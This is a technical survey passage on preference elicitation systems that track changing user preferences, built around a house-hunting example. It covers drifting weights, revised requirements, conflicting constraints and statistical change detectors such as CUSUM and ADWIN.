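| Estimated gap between A and B | 4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Variance of the gap | 8 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Variance of the two weights' sum | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Variance of the garage's weight | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The answer reduces only the uncertainty about the gap. It gives no information about the weight of a garage, which both houses have, or about the sum of the other two weights. If the system kept asking about A and B, its estimate of how the garden pair compares with the metro would stay fairly certain, but its estimates of how either compares with a garage would become less and less certain.

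A second choice of B leaves the houses almost tied, and a third puts B ahead by 1.2. If the same learner assumed fixed weights ($\varepsilon = 0$), its uncertainty would only shrink. After 20 comparisons of these houses, the variance of the gap would be about 2, and the user would have to choose B twelve times in a row before the ranking changed. With real answers, the change would take longer in both cases, because noise still makes a user with weights of 4 and 6 pick A about a third of the time.

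Szczecinski and Tihon also describe versions in which $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the number of days since the last comparison, which suits a house hunter who comes back after a month. In other versions, the weights also shrink towards zero between comparisons. Modelling the temporary shifts in the job-choice experiments would require the weights to move back towards their earlier values instead.

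### The perceptron's constant step

Many elicitation systems use a much simpler rule, the *perceptron update*:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big(\psi(\text{chosen}) - \psi(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If the user chooses B over A and the step size $\eta$ is 1, the metro's weight rises by 1 and the garden pair's weight falls by 1. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* uses this update and explicitly assumes that the user's preferences are stationary.

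In this basic form, a rule that moves the weights after every answer doesn't follow a user whose preferences change. The weights are the starting weights plus $\eta$ times the sum of all the differences so far, so an answer from the first minute counts as much as the latest one. If the weights start at zero, five choices of A followed by five of B leave the houses tied, as in CLEO.

Forgetting comes in when the step also depends on how surprising the answer was. Defresne and colleagues multiply the perceptron's step by

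$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,u(\text{chosen}) - u(\text{rejected})}}$$

where $u$ is the utility under the current weights. An expected answer hardly moves the weights, and a surprising one moves them by nearly the full step. With $\eta = 1$ and weights starting at zero, two choices of B are enough to reverse the ranking after five choices of A, and three are enough after twenty. The early choices of A mostly confirmed what the weights already predicted, so they added little that later answers had to undo.

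This kind of forgetting worsens results when preferences are stable. In a computer-configuration test with fixed weights, the smoothed update ended with an average utility loss of 4.9%, and refitting to all past answers after every question reduced this to 2.2%. On a routing task, the losses were closer, at 0.6% and 0.5% respectively. Refitting also made several passes over the data, so retaining older answers may not explain the whole gain.

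The constant step is closely related to the random walk. Szczecinski and Tihon show that holding the variance in their update constant and ignoring $h$ gives a gradient step of fixed size, the same kind of rule as the Elo system for rating chess players. A constant $\eta$ therefore amounts to treating every weight as equally uncertain at all times, whereas the random-walk learner moves a weight further when its variance is higher. If two options differ only in a garage, whose weight has variance 25, and a metro, whose weight has variance 5, and the errors in the two weight estimates are unrelated, the random-walk learner moves the garage's weight five times as far as the metro's, while the perceptron moves both by the same amount.

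How large should a constant step be? Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains*, proves a bound for Elo ratings of players whose true skills change. Once the effect of the starting ratings has faded, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{\Delta + 2\eta^2}{\kappa}$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the true ratings are expected to move between games, and $\kappa$, the rate at which old errors fade, is proportional to $\eta$. A small step makes the $\Delta$ part large because the ratings lag, and a large step makes the other part large because they chase noise. The best step grows with the square root of $\Delta$, so if $\Delta$ quadruples, the step should double.

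This guidance is useful, but the guarantee doesn't directly apply to elicitation. Zanetti's proof assumes that who plays whom doesn't depend on the current ratings, though Zanetti suggests it could be extended to cases where a small change in the ratings changes the matchups only slightly. CLEO's solver picks the best house under the current weights, and a tiny change in the weights can make it pick a completely different house.

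### Smaller weights or noisier answers

Comparisons determine the ratios between weights but not their overall scale. In the earlier example of long questionnaires, doubling the noise cuts House A's share of choices from 81% to 67%. Halving both weights, to 5 and 3, has the same effect on every comparison, so no set of comparisons can distinguish doubled noise from halved weights.

Szczecinski and Tihon similarly prove that, in their tracker, doubling the noise scale and multiplying both the starting variance and $\varepsilon$ by four doubles every estimated weight but leaves every prediction unchanged. The size of $\varepsilon$ can therefore be interpreted only once the noise scale is fixed.

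In practice a system has to fix the scale by convention, for instance by holding the noise constant, which makes fatigue look like a general loss of interest. The solver still recommends the same house, but the system's confidence in it changes, which affects any rule that stops asking questions once confidence is high enough.

A change in a single weight can also look like noise if the system asks about only one pair. If the garden's weight falls from 10 to 8, the gap between A and B halves, and the user again picks A 67% of the time. The system can distinguish the two explanations by offering two houses that differ only in whether they are near the metro. The user should pick the one near the metro 91% of the time if the noise is unchanged and 75% if it has doubled. The fall from 10 to 4 is easier to recognise, because symmetric noise can't make the user choose the less preferred house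 more than half the time. But the system needs many answers to establish that the user chooses B that often.

### A simulated shift between two priorities

*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) tests a system for summarising product reviews on a simulated user whose weights drift. The system sorts review sentences into ten product aspects and learns how much the user cares about each. It selects sentences that fit its current estimate, a language model rewrites them as a summary, and the user rates the summary between 0 and 1. A rating above the user's recent average raises the estimated weights of the aspects that the selected sentences covered, and a rating below it lowers them. The weights always sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall.

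In the drift test, the simulated user's priority shifted linearly from aspect 6 to aspect 5. One variant of the system always selected the highest-scoring sentences, with a penalty for repetition. The other added random noise to the scores, so it sometimes selected sentences about aspects with lower estimated weights. Both lagged behind the user, but the random variant gradually moved weight to aspect 5 after the shift. The deterministic variant recovered less well, both in its estimated weights and in the sentences it selected.

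Roy and colleagues attribute the lag to feedback arriving only after each summary, and the weaker recovery to the deterministic variant getting locked into its early selections. The same could happen in a housing search, where a system that gave gardens the most weight would keep proposing houses with gardens and learn little from the user's answers about how much the metro now matters. The learning rate probably adds to the lag because it shrinks during the session, so the system adjusts to late changes in smaller steps than to early ones.

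The experiment is weaker evidence about drift than it first appears, because the deterministic variant's poor recovery may partly reflect a general weakness in this setting. In a separate test with the same number of aspects, apparently without drift, the variant did almost no better than a version that never learned from feedback, although it clearly beat that version with five, fifteen or twenty aspects. The user was also simulated, and rated summaries instead of comparing options.

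The paper includes a theoretical bound too, which grows with the total distance the weights travel:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert_1$$

Rescaled to sum to 1, the house hunter's two weights go from 0.625 and 0.375 to 0.4 and 0.6, so $V_T$ is 0.45 whether the change happens at one question or over ten. The bound therefore doesn't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. It also limits only a loss computed from the ratings, and the authors note that it doesn't show that the system recovers the user's true weights.

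### Where smooth paths break

A random walk has difficulty modeling sudden jumps. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the chance that a weight falls by 6 between two questions is about one in a billion, while the chance of a slip is about one in five. The learner therefore treats the first new answers mostly as slips and spreads the change over several questions. A larger $\varepsilon$ would let it adapt faster, but with $\varepsilon = 9$, a fall of 6 is only moderately unusual and a single choice of B puts B ahead. The recommendation would then flip every time a user slipped, even if their preferences hadn't changed.

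Zanetti's analysis has the same problem. Its bound on the error at any given moment gets worse as the largest possible single change in the ratings increases. A separate result allows occasional abrupt changes, but it covers only ratings averaged over a long period, so it is little help to someone choosing a house this week.

Campigotto tested sudden changes with a simulated user who switched between five value functions during the search. At the last switch, only the weight of the second objective changed, from 0.26 to 0.10. The original learner, which treated old and new answers alike, ended up more than 35% away from the best solution. The version that detected changes and discounted old answers mostly stayed within 10% when it received ten examples per round.

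Random walks are also poorly suited to learning which constraints matter. CLEO starts with 10,700 candidate constraints in the housing task, nearly all with a true weight of zero. If each weight could take a random step at every question, the irrelevant ones would soon add a lot of uncertainty to every house's score, and the full covariance matrix would have more than 100 million entries. Szczecinski and Tihon avoid the large matrix by keeping only the variances, but the irrelevant weights would still drift. If only the non-zero weights could drift, the model would miss any constraint that starts to matter halfway through.

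The assumption that steps are independent is also doubtful. In the job-choice experiments, the weights of unrelated attributes shifted together in favour of the leading option. A model can allow for this with correlated steps, but someone has to specify the correlations, which would depend on which house is leading.

Finally, a fall from 10 to 4 may reflect a new condition rather than weight drift. Suppose the house hunter now wants a garden and a quiet street only if the house also has a third feature, and 40% of the houses with both have it. The pair is then worth 10 in houses with the third feature and 0 in the rest. A model that can change only the weights might estimate the average, about 4, which is wrong for every house with the pair.

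## Changes in what a requirement says

Suppose the house hunter starts working from home, and a garden on a quiet street now has value only if the house also has a study. The requirement $x_1 \wedge x_2$ has become $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_4$, where $x_4$ means "has a study". This is *formula revision*, preference drift in which the logical content of a constraint changes.

Adding a condition is only one of the possible edits:

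| Edit | Before | After | Houses affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | garden AND quiet street | garden AND quiet street AND study | garden and quiet street, but no study |
| Drop a condition | garden AND quiet street | garden | garden on a busy road |
| Move a threshold | metro within 1 km | metro within 500 m | metro between 500 m and 1 km away |
| Bring in an attribute | nothing about internet | fast internet | any with fast internet |
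| Make a soft constraint hard | a study adds to the score | no house without a study | any without a study |

A single change can also combine several edits. Campigotto imagines a customer who wants a family house with a big garden but would accept a flat downtown at a good price if there are shops within walking distance and free parking nearby. The exception adds an "or" and several new conditions to the original wish, and no conjunction of up to three conditions can express the resulting requirement.

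Comparisons can reveal little about whether a soft constraint has become hard. The garden constraint has a weight of 10 and the metro constraint a weight of 6, so a house that satisfies the garden constraint already beats any house that doesn't, just as it would if the constraint were hard. The difference matters only when no affordable house satisfies the garden constraint. If the constraint is soft, the solver can then recommend the best affordable house, but if it is hard, the user would reject them all. A comparison makes the user pick one of two houses, so it can't show that both are unacceptable. CLEO needs to know the hard constraints in advance, and a user who develops a new one has to say so.

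### A jump between two weights

In a model with a separate weight for every conjunction, adding the study moves the whole weight from one conjunction to another:

$$w_{12}: 10 \to 0, \qquad w_{124}: 0 \to 10$$

The change is *sparse*, because only two of the 10,700 candidate weights in the housing task move. It is also a jump, because each moves by the full 10.

A random walk fits this jump poorly, as it does any jump, and it treats the two changes as unrelated even though one edit causes both. The old answers hinder CLEO from adapting to the edit, as they do with weight drift. Its penalty on the sum of the weights does not interfere, because that sum is 16 before and after the edit.

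Intermediate weights are also meaningful. If $w_{12} = 4$ and $w_{124} = 6$, the garden and the quiet street are worth 4 without a study and 10 with one. The weights can therefore represent someone who gradually loses interest in houses without a study. This is one way to interpret Campigotto and colleagues' suggestion that formulas could change gradually.

If requirements usually change by one condition at a time, a system could search a much smaller space. Starting from $x_1 \wedge x_2$, there are 38 conditions to add, 2 to drop and 76 ways to swap one condition for another, so only 116 of the 10,699 other candidates are a single edit away. Even if every comparison halved the possibilities and the user made no mistakes, it would take seven answers to identify one of the 116 edits and fourteen to identify one of the 10,699 candidates. CLEO doesn't use this shortcut, and its penalty treats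 a triple that extends the current requirement like any other triple.

CLEO's candidates also have at most three conditions. If the house hunter went on to insist that the garden face south, the requirement would have four, and CLEO could not represent it. Allowing conjunctions of four conditions would add 91,390 candidates.

### Why comparisons seldom reveal the edit

Adding the study lowers a house's score only if the house has the garden and the quiet street but no study. If both houses in a comparison are like this, both lose 10 points and the gap between them stays the same. The gap changes only if exactly one of them is. Suppose that the garden, the quiet street, the metro and the study are independent of one another and that half of all houses have each. One house in eight then loses its 10 points, and the share of random pairs in which the gap changes is

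$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 22\%$$

A change in the weight of $x_1 \wedge x_2$ would affect every pair in which exactly one house has both a garden and a quiet street, which is $2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} = 37.5\%$ of pairs.

The user's answer often stays the same even when the gap between two houses' scores changes. Once the requirement includes a study, a house with the garden, the quiet street and the metro but no study falls from 16 points to 6, and still beats a house with none of these. Across all combinations, adding the study reverses the user's preference in only about 5.5% of random pairs and creates or breaks a tie in another 11%. A session of 22 random comparisons would therefore contain about one reversal, which could easily be mistaken for a slip. If the weight of the garden pair instead falls from 10 to 4, the preference reverses in 9.4% of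 pairs.

These percentages depend on which houses are for sale. If nine in ten houses with a garden on a quiet street had a study, the edit would affect only about 5% of pairs. Overlooking the edit would also matter less, because most houses the system recommended would have a study anyway.

It helps here that CLEO doesn't choose its comparisons at random. Until a learned constraint mentions the study, CLEO assigns it at random, so half the versions of House A have one. House A beats House B 10 to 6 with a study and loses 0 to 6 without one, so the edit reverses about half of the comparisons between them.

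But these answers don't identify the new formula, because "garden AND study" and "quiet street AND study" explain them as well as the full triple does. To separate the three, CLEO would need to propose, for example, a house on a busy road with a garden and a study. Campigotto and colleagues point out that an incomplete formula is sometimes good enough. If a user dislikes only the combination of three conditions, a system that has learned to avoid one of them can already find a favourite option. For the house hunter, "garden AND study" is not good enough, because a solver using it could choose a house on a busy road.

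### Conditions the model doesn't contain

The example so far has included having a study among CLEO's 40 conditions. If that condition is missing, the learner can't distinguish two houses that differ only in having a study. With the answer noise from CLEO's experiments, the user picks House A over House B 81% of the time when A has a study and 9% of the time when it doesn't. If half the versions of A have one, A wins about 45% of the time. The learner then gives the garden pair and the metro almost the same weight, and more comparisons would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

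In *Coactive Critiquing* (2016), Teso, Dragone and Passerini let the user supply a condition that is missing from the system's model. They argue that combining known attributes in advance wouldn't be enough, because there would be too many combinations and none would include an entirely new criterion.

Their algorithm proposes a single option, and the user changes it into a better one. A tourist might replace Central Park with the Museum of Modern Art. The algorithm then checks whether one set of weights could rank the new option above the old one for every change so far. If not, it prompts the user to explain why the latest change was an improvement. The explanation, called a critique, might be that the tourist prefers indoor activities in winter. An interface turns the critique into a new feature with a weight of 0, and a perceptron update then adjusts all the weights, including the new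 one.

Suppose the system proposes a house with a garden and a quiet street, and the user adds a study. Without a feature for studies, the two versions have the same score whatever the weights are, so the check fails at once and the system asks why. The user explains that the garden and the quiet street are no use without a study. The system adds a feature for the combination of all three, and its weight rises from 0 to 1. But $w_{12}$ stays at 10, because both versions have the garden and the quiet street. The system now prefers the version with a study, but it still ranks House A, which has no study, above House B, and only further answers can correct this. If the user had instead said "Because it has a study", the system would have added $x_4$ on its own, which raises the score of every house with a study.

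The check can't tell whether a feature is missing or the user has changed their mind. If the user once changed House B into House A and now changes House A into House B, no weights can fit both answers, even with new features, because the houses are the same. Since the algorithm never discards an answer, it would ask for a critique in every later round. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that noisy answers could have this effect, but it didn't happen in their experiments. They also tried a more elaborate test that estimated whether noise or a missing feature was the more likely cause of the inconsistency, and saw no improvement.

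The paper proves a bound on regret, which is the average utility that the user loses per round because the proposals are not the best possible ones:

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{2R}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}\,\|w^*\| + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t + \eta_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $w^*$ is the vector of true weights, and $R$ bounds the size of the feature vectors. $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that the user's change achieves, and $\xi_t$ allows for mistakes in that change. The new term, $\eta_t$, is the part of the improvement that the current features can't represent. If the user adds a study for a gain of 10 and no feature represents studies, $\eta_t$ is 10. The first term of the bound shrinks as the session continues, but if the feature stays missing and this happens every round, the average of $\eta_t$ stays at 10 and the bound never approaches zero.

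In one experiment, the options were points on a 100-by-100 grid containing 50 rectangles, and each of 20 simulated users had their own preferences about which rectangles a point should be inside. The algorithm began with two of the 50 features. Its median loss reached zero after 41 rounds, when it had acquired about 30 features. A learner with all 50 features from the start needed 11 rounds, and learners with a fixed 80% or less of the features never reached zero. In a harder trip-planning task, the algorithm did about as well from round 50 onwards as a learner that started with 60% of the features, though it used roughly a quarter as many.

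A few relevant features can therefore replace a much larger fixed set, but 30 explanations are a lot to ask of a real person. The simulated users also always gave a genuine reason, though not always the main one. Although the paper cites psychological work on people who discover their criteria as they explore, its simulated users have a fixed utility function from the start and reveal it piece by piece. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when the requirement itself changes.

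### Revising stated preferences

Users can also say what they now prefer, and the system must then decide which of their earlier statements still hold. Most formal work on this adapts the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. In that theory, a person accepts a new belief and gives up as few old ones as possible. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, credit Hansson with applying this approach to preferences in 1995. Hansson's model covers newly discovered options, but not how preferences interact with beliefs.

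Some new preferences add to earlier ones without contradicting them. Chomicki, in *Database Querying under Changing Preferences*, describes a user who asks a database for the most recent car of each make and gets a 2002 Volkswagen and a 1997 Kia. The user didn't want the Kia, and adds that a Volkswagen is better than any other make of the same year. The database also contains a 1997 Volkswagen, which now ranks above the Kia but below the 2002 Volkswagen, so the Kia disappears from the results. *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision* calls this kind of change a refinement. An overriding revision, by contrast, can drop old preferences that conflict with the new one.

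Overriding is harder because some preferences follow from others. Suppose the house hunter has ranked House A above House B and House B above House C, which implies that A is above C. After a second visit, C seems better than A. To accept this, the house hunter has to give up "A above C" and at least one of the two comparisons that imply it. Keeping "A above B" gives the order C, A, B, and keeping "B above C" gives B, C, A. *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* (2022) discusses the same case and argues against the order C, B, A, because it keeps neither comparison when it could have kept one, but this argument doesn't decide between the other two orders.

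Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give up as few comparisons as possible. Both candidates require giving up two, and the algorithm would settle on C, A, B only because of the order in which it removes comparisons. Cadilhac and colleagues keep only what the candidates have in common, which here is the new preference, so House B has no place in the ranking until the user says more. In other cases they can break the tie by first giving up preferences that depend on others. For example, someone who likes white wine with fish would give up the preference about wine before the one about fish.

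One of Chomicki's methods ranks options by the new preference wherever it applies and by the old ones everywhere else. The method fails for these three houses because it puts C above A but leaves A above B and B above C, so the ranking is circular.

The method works if the house hunter states a general requirement instead of comparing two houses. Suppose C has a study, A doesn't, and the house hunter now ranks every house with a study above every house without one. If B has a study, the new order is B, C, A. Otherwise, it is C, A, B. These are the same two candidates as before, but the requirement now determines which one to use. The drawback is that a study then outweighs everything else, even for someone who would give it up for a shorter commute.

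*Preference Change* also gives an example close to the house hunter's new condition. Someone who prefers fish to soup tastes a delicious soup and learns it contains turmeric, which they had never heard of. From then on they prefer soup whenever turmeric is available. The revision adds turmeric to the vocabulary and makes the old preference conditional, so they still prefer fish when there is no turmeric. For the house hunter, the new statement would be that B is better than A if A has no study, and the revision would keep A above B if A has one. A weight of 10 for the triple and 6 for the metro gives these rankings.

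In *Commitments to Preferences in Dialogue*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2011) studied recorded conversations in which people arranged meetings. About 10% of the conversational moves revised or corrected an earlier preference, but not all of these were changes of mind. For example, one speaker withdrew an offer to meet on a Thursday after noticing they had misread a time.

The paper gives rules for updating a system's model of each speaker's preferences. If both speakers have agreed on a week and one then says it won't work, the system stops planning around that week but doesn't record a dislike of it. If someone answers "No, I can't" to a proposal for the morning of the 25th, they might be rejecting the date or only the morning, so the system waits for more information. Similarly, when a house hunter says "not this one", the objection could be to the garden, the street or the study.

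The researchers compared the rules with the judgments of three people on three new conversations. The rules agreed with these annotators on 86% of corrections on average, and the annotators agreed with one another on 81%. The rules' agreement with each annotator was 71%, 86% and 100%, but this much variation is expected because the test had only seven corrections.

### When no house is left

A new hard constraint can rule out every option. Suppose that the house hunter now insists on a budget of 300,000 euros, a garden and a quiet street. There are four houses for sale:

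| House | Price (euros) | Garden | Quiet street | Study | Near the metro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280,000 | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | 250,000 | no | no | no | yes |
| C | 340,000 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | 290,000 | yes | no | yes | no |

Only House A qualifies. When the house hunter adds that the house must have a study, nothing does.

A *minimal conflict* is a set of requirements that no house meets in full, but removing any one of them leaves at least one house that meets the rest. Here it consists of the budget, the quiet street and the study. The garden isn't part of the conflict, so the system shouldn't ask the user to reconsider it. A *minimal correction* is a set of requirements that the user can give up to make a house available, where keeping any one of them would leave no house. There are three of these here. Giving up the budget leads to House C, giving up the quiet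 street leads to House D, and giving up the study leads back to House A.

Minimal corrections can differ in length. If the house hunter adds the metro as a requirement, they can give up the metro and one other requirement, either the budget, the quiet street or the study. Or they can keep the metro and the budget and give up the garden, the quiet street and the study, which leads to House B. This longer correction is still minimal because restoring any of the three requirements would rule out House B.

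QuickXplain finds a minimal conflict by splitting the list of requirements in half and testing which parts the conflict needs. For the first four requirements, the algorithm starts by holding the budget and the garden fixed. Adding the quiet street still leaves House A, so the conflict must include the study. Adding the study instead leaves House D, so the conflict must also include the quiet street. The algorithm then holds these two fixed and tests the other half. The quiet street and the study together allow House C, but adding the budget rules it out, so the conflict is complete without the garden. On a long list, this saves many tests because the algorithm can discard a whole group of irrelevant requirements at once.

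FastDiag uses a similar strategy to find a minimal correction without working out the conflicts first. It takes the requirements in order of importance and keeps the most important ones as far as possible. If the budget comes first and the study last, it drops the study and returns to House A, which the user has just ruled out. If the newest requirement comes first, followed by the budget, the garden and the quiet street, it drops the quiet street and proposes House D.

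If the budget is a hard constraint and every other requirement is soft, a Max-SMT solver meets the budget by dropping the requirements with the smallest total weight. This works for requirements whose weights the system has already learned, but when the user has only just mentioned the study, the system has no comparisons from which to learn the study's weight.

Some conflicts involve rules that the user never stated. In CLEO's housing experiment, one hard constraint prevents a location with shops nearby from having both a garden and a garage. A user who asks for all three needs to see this rule in the explanation, but no correction can remove it.

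### Requirements that outlive their reasons

Minimal change works well when a user asks for a study and wants nothing else to change. The budget and the garden still matter, so the system doesn't have to ask about them again. Minimal change also preserves the part of an old preference that is still true, such as preferring A to B when A has a study.

Minimal revision fails when someone drops a requirement without mentioning it. Suppose the house hunter asked for a garage, later gives up the car, and now asks for a house near the metro. These requirements don't contradict each other, so a minimal revision keeps both, and the solver goes on excluding cheaper houses without a garage. A conflict arises only if no affordable house meets both requirements. Even then, a system that ranks the garage above the budget would suggest spending more to get a garage the house hunter no longer needs.

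*Preference Change* (Cadilhac and colleagues) discusses a similar case. A smoker decides that a healthy life without nagging friends matters more than cigarettes. In the revised model, the smoker prefers not to smoke if that brings peace, but would still rather smoke if it doesn't. This is accurate at first because the craving remains. After some months, the craving turns into an aversion without new information or deliberation, and the model is wrong until it is updated with the new preference.

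In the job-choice experiments, one new fact about location also changed people's ratings of the jobs' other features, which a minimal revision would have left alone. This is another reason for caution about the formal theories, which describe how to stay consistent while changing as little as possible, because people may have no particular tendency to do that.

A system can avoid some of these errors by storing what a requirement is for. Cadilhac and colleagues allow for preferences that serve a goal. Someone who would rather drive to the shops than take the bus will normally prefer the bus after learning that the car parks are full. If the system had stored that the house hunter wanted the garage for the car, it would have had a reason to drop the garage requirement, or at least ask about it, when the house hunter gave up the car. The "why" question in *Coactive Critiquing* could bring out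 such reasons, but the algorithm stores an answer only as a condition on the options, so it can't store whether the house hunter owns a car, which isn't a property of any house.

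## Telling a change of preference from a mistaken answer

Suppose a house hunter has picked House A over House B every time so far, but now picks B. House A has a garden and a quiet street but no study, while House B has metro access and none of those features. The new answer may be a mistake, or the weight of "garden AND quiet street" may have fallen from 10 to 4. The garden and quiet street may also now count only if the house has a study.

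### One surprising answer

The probit model, with the same noise as in CLEO's experiments, gives the chance of choosing B under each explanation. Suppose that before this answer there was a 90% chance of no change, a 5% chance of the weight drift and a 5% chance of the formula revision. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the chance of the answer and divides by the total. For "no change" this gives

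$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.186}{0.90 \times 0.186 + 0.05 \times 0.673 + 0.05 \times 0.910} = 0.68$$

The system then asks the same question again and gets the same answer. Finally it offers House A with a study added, and the user prefers this to B.

| Explanation | Chance of choosing B over A | Before | After B | After B again | After A with a study beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19% | 90% | 68% | 33% | 38% |
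| Weight drift | 67% | 5% | 14% | 24% | 11% |
| Formula revision | 91% | 5% | 18% | 44% | 51% |

After one reversal, a slip is still about twice as likely as the two kinds of change combined. The repeated answer makes a change of some kind more likely than not. The third answer makes weight drift less likely, but it doesn't distinguish a slip from a revision, because the user picks A with a study 81% of the time under both. After three questions, the most likely explanation has a probability of only about one half.

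These figures depend on invented prior probabilities. In the snack experiment described earlier, about 3 choices in 100 reflected a real change. If the prior probability of change is 3%, split evenly between the two kinds, "no change" still has a probability of 63% after two reversals.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so a slip on the first question doesn't make a slip on the second more likely. That assumption is doubtful when the same question is asked twice. Someone who misread House A's listing will probably misread it again, and someone who remembers their last answer may repeat it. If the second answer has a 50% chance of being a copy of the first, the chance of "no change" after two reversals rises from 33% to 58%.

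The inference also depends on the assumed distribution of slips. Under the model, slips between houses 20 points apart are so rare that a single choice of the worse house would make it practically certain that the person's preferences had changed. But people also press the wrong button, and if they do so once in 100 answers, such slips are more than 2,000 times as common as the model implies.

Methods that discard any weights contradicting an answer treat every mistaken answer as a true preference. *Preference Construction* (2025) found that on two datasets one such method did worse with 80 comparisons than with 60, because the extra comparisons added biased answers.

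### A fall in prediction accuracy

The three-way calculation works only if someone has listed the possible changes in advance, but general change detectors don't need such a list. The simplest kind tracks whether the system predicted each answer correctly and raises an alarm when too many recent predictions were wrong. Campigotto's version of BC-EMO, for example, monitors accuracy for a fall.

Suppose the system flags a change of preference when at least three of its last five predictions are wrong. If every question has the same gap as A and B, this happens in about 5% of five-answer windows when nothing has changed, and in 80% of windows that fall entirely after the weight drift. Flagging every error would detect a change sooner, but it would also flag 19% of a stable user's answers.

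*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses a trigger close to this fast extreme. The system chooses which language model's response to show each of 1,500 users and predicts the user's rating. It keeps a running average of the size of its prediction errors for each user, giving the latest error a weight of 0.7. A new error larger than the average triggers an alarm, unless the average is already very small. The average responds to a change within one interaction, but the alarm goes off in about 40% of interactions.

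With pairwise comparisons, the same trigger would fire at every mistaken answer. If the system expects A with 81% confidence, choosing A gives an error of 0.19 and choosing B gives an error of 0.81. The running average of these errors is always below 0.81, so the error from choosing B always exceeds it and sets off the trigger.

PEARL can tolerate frequent alarms because each one makes the system only slightly less certain about the features that led to the error. In a test, the researchers reversed some users' ratings, so that each user's best response became the worst. When they did this to half of the users, the alarm and its effect on uncertainty raised the average reward from 0.616 to 0.641. With stable users, the full system scored 0.681, against 0.684 for one that always showed the response with the highest predicted rating, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence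 that an alarm can be useful without being accurate. But the changes were simulated and extreme, the users gave graded ratings, and the main test kept only the 18.5% of interactions in which a user's ratings of the four responses differed widely. That excluded close comparisons, where slips and changes are hardest to tell apart in housing.

### Adding up the evidence

A count of errors treats all wrong predictions alike, although a surprising answer to an easy question says more than one to a close call. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in the 1950s, weighs each answer by how much better a change would explain it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule as

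$$W_n = \max\{0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell_n\}, \qquad \ell_n = \ln\frac{P(\text{answer } n \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{answer } n \mid \text{no change})}$$

The procedure signals a change when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. Before a change, $\ell_n$ is negative on average, so $W_n$ keeps returning to zero. After the change, $\ell_n$ is positive on average and $W_n$ rises.

For a fall in the garden pair's weight from 10 to 4, each choice of B over A adds 1.29 and each choice of A subtracts 0.91. A threshold of 2.5 therefore needs two choices of B in a row, or a longer sequence in which B wins often enough. If the system kept asking about these two houses, the result would be:

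| Threshold | Average answers before a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in 22 answers | Average answers needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | about 34 | 47% | 3.7 |
| 3.8 | about 160 | about 12% | about 6 |

Using the lower threshold would mean falsely detecting a change in almost half of all sessions of 22 comparisons, the average length with three soft constraints. The higher threshold causes far fewer false alarms, but detecting a real change with it takes more than a quarter of such a session.

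A better detector could not avoid this trade-off. Xie and colleagues give a lower limit on the average delay, which holds when false alarms are rare:

$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per answer, and $D$ is the average of $\ell_n$ after the change. For the weight drift, $D$ is 0.57, so each tenfold cut in false alarms requires about four more answers. The formula revision changes the answers to this question more sharply, so $D$ is 1.25 and the same cut requires only about two more. If the weight fell only from 10 to 8, the cut would take about 40 more answers, but missing that change would also matter less because the user would still prefer A.

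CUSUM has the best worst-case guarantee, but *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, points out that no procedure with a given average time to a false alarm has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. The test also requires a description of the new preferences, which an elicitation system lacks.

The assumed noise level is another weak point. If fatigue doubles the standard deviation of the noise, the lower threshold produces a false alarm about every 12 answers instead of every 34. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) found the same problem in records of computer processor use. When the researchers set the noise level to half its best-fitting value, their detector raised so many false alarms that it kept restarting. Setting the noise level four times too high did much less harm.

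### Comparing old answers with recent ones

An adaptive window requires no guess about the new preferences. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, takes in a series of numbers between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. It tries every way of splitting the series into an older and a newer part, and raises an alarm if the averages of any two parts differ by more than

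$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{1}{n_1}$$

The two parts contain $n_0$ and $n_1$ answers, $n$ is their total, and $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is steady and shrinks when the rate changes.

For 22 answers split in half, with $\delta = 0.05$, ADWIN detects a change only if the averages differ by 0.82. The weight drift raises the error rate on A and B from 19% to 67%, a difference of 0.49. Even if all of the last eleven answers contradicted the system, the difference would be 0.81, and ADWIN would not detect the change. Detecting a difference of 0.49 takes about 37 answers on each side. A larger $\delta$ shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and the required difference changes slowly because $\delta$ is inside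 a logarithm.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves a bound on false alarms for a detector designed for comparisons. For each pair, the detector adds up how far the answers depart from the expected preference, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. A lasting change eventually pushes the sum over the threshold, because its contribution grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the detector keeps a separate sum for each pair, and CLEO seldom asks about the same pair twice.

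### Estimating the time since the last change

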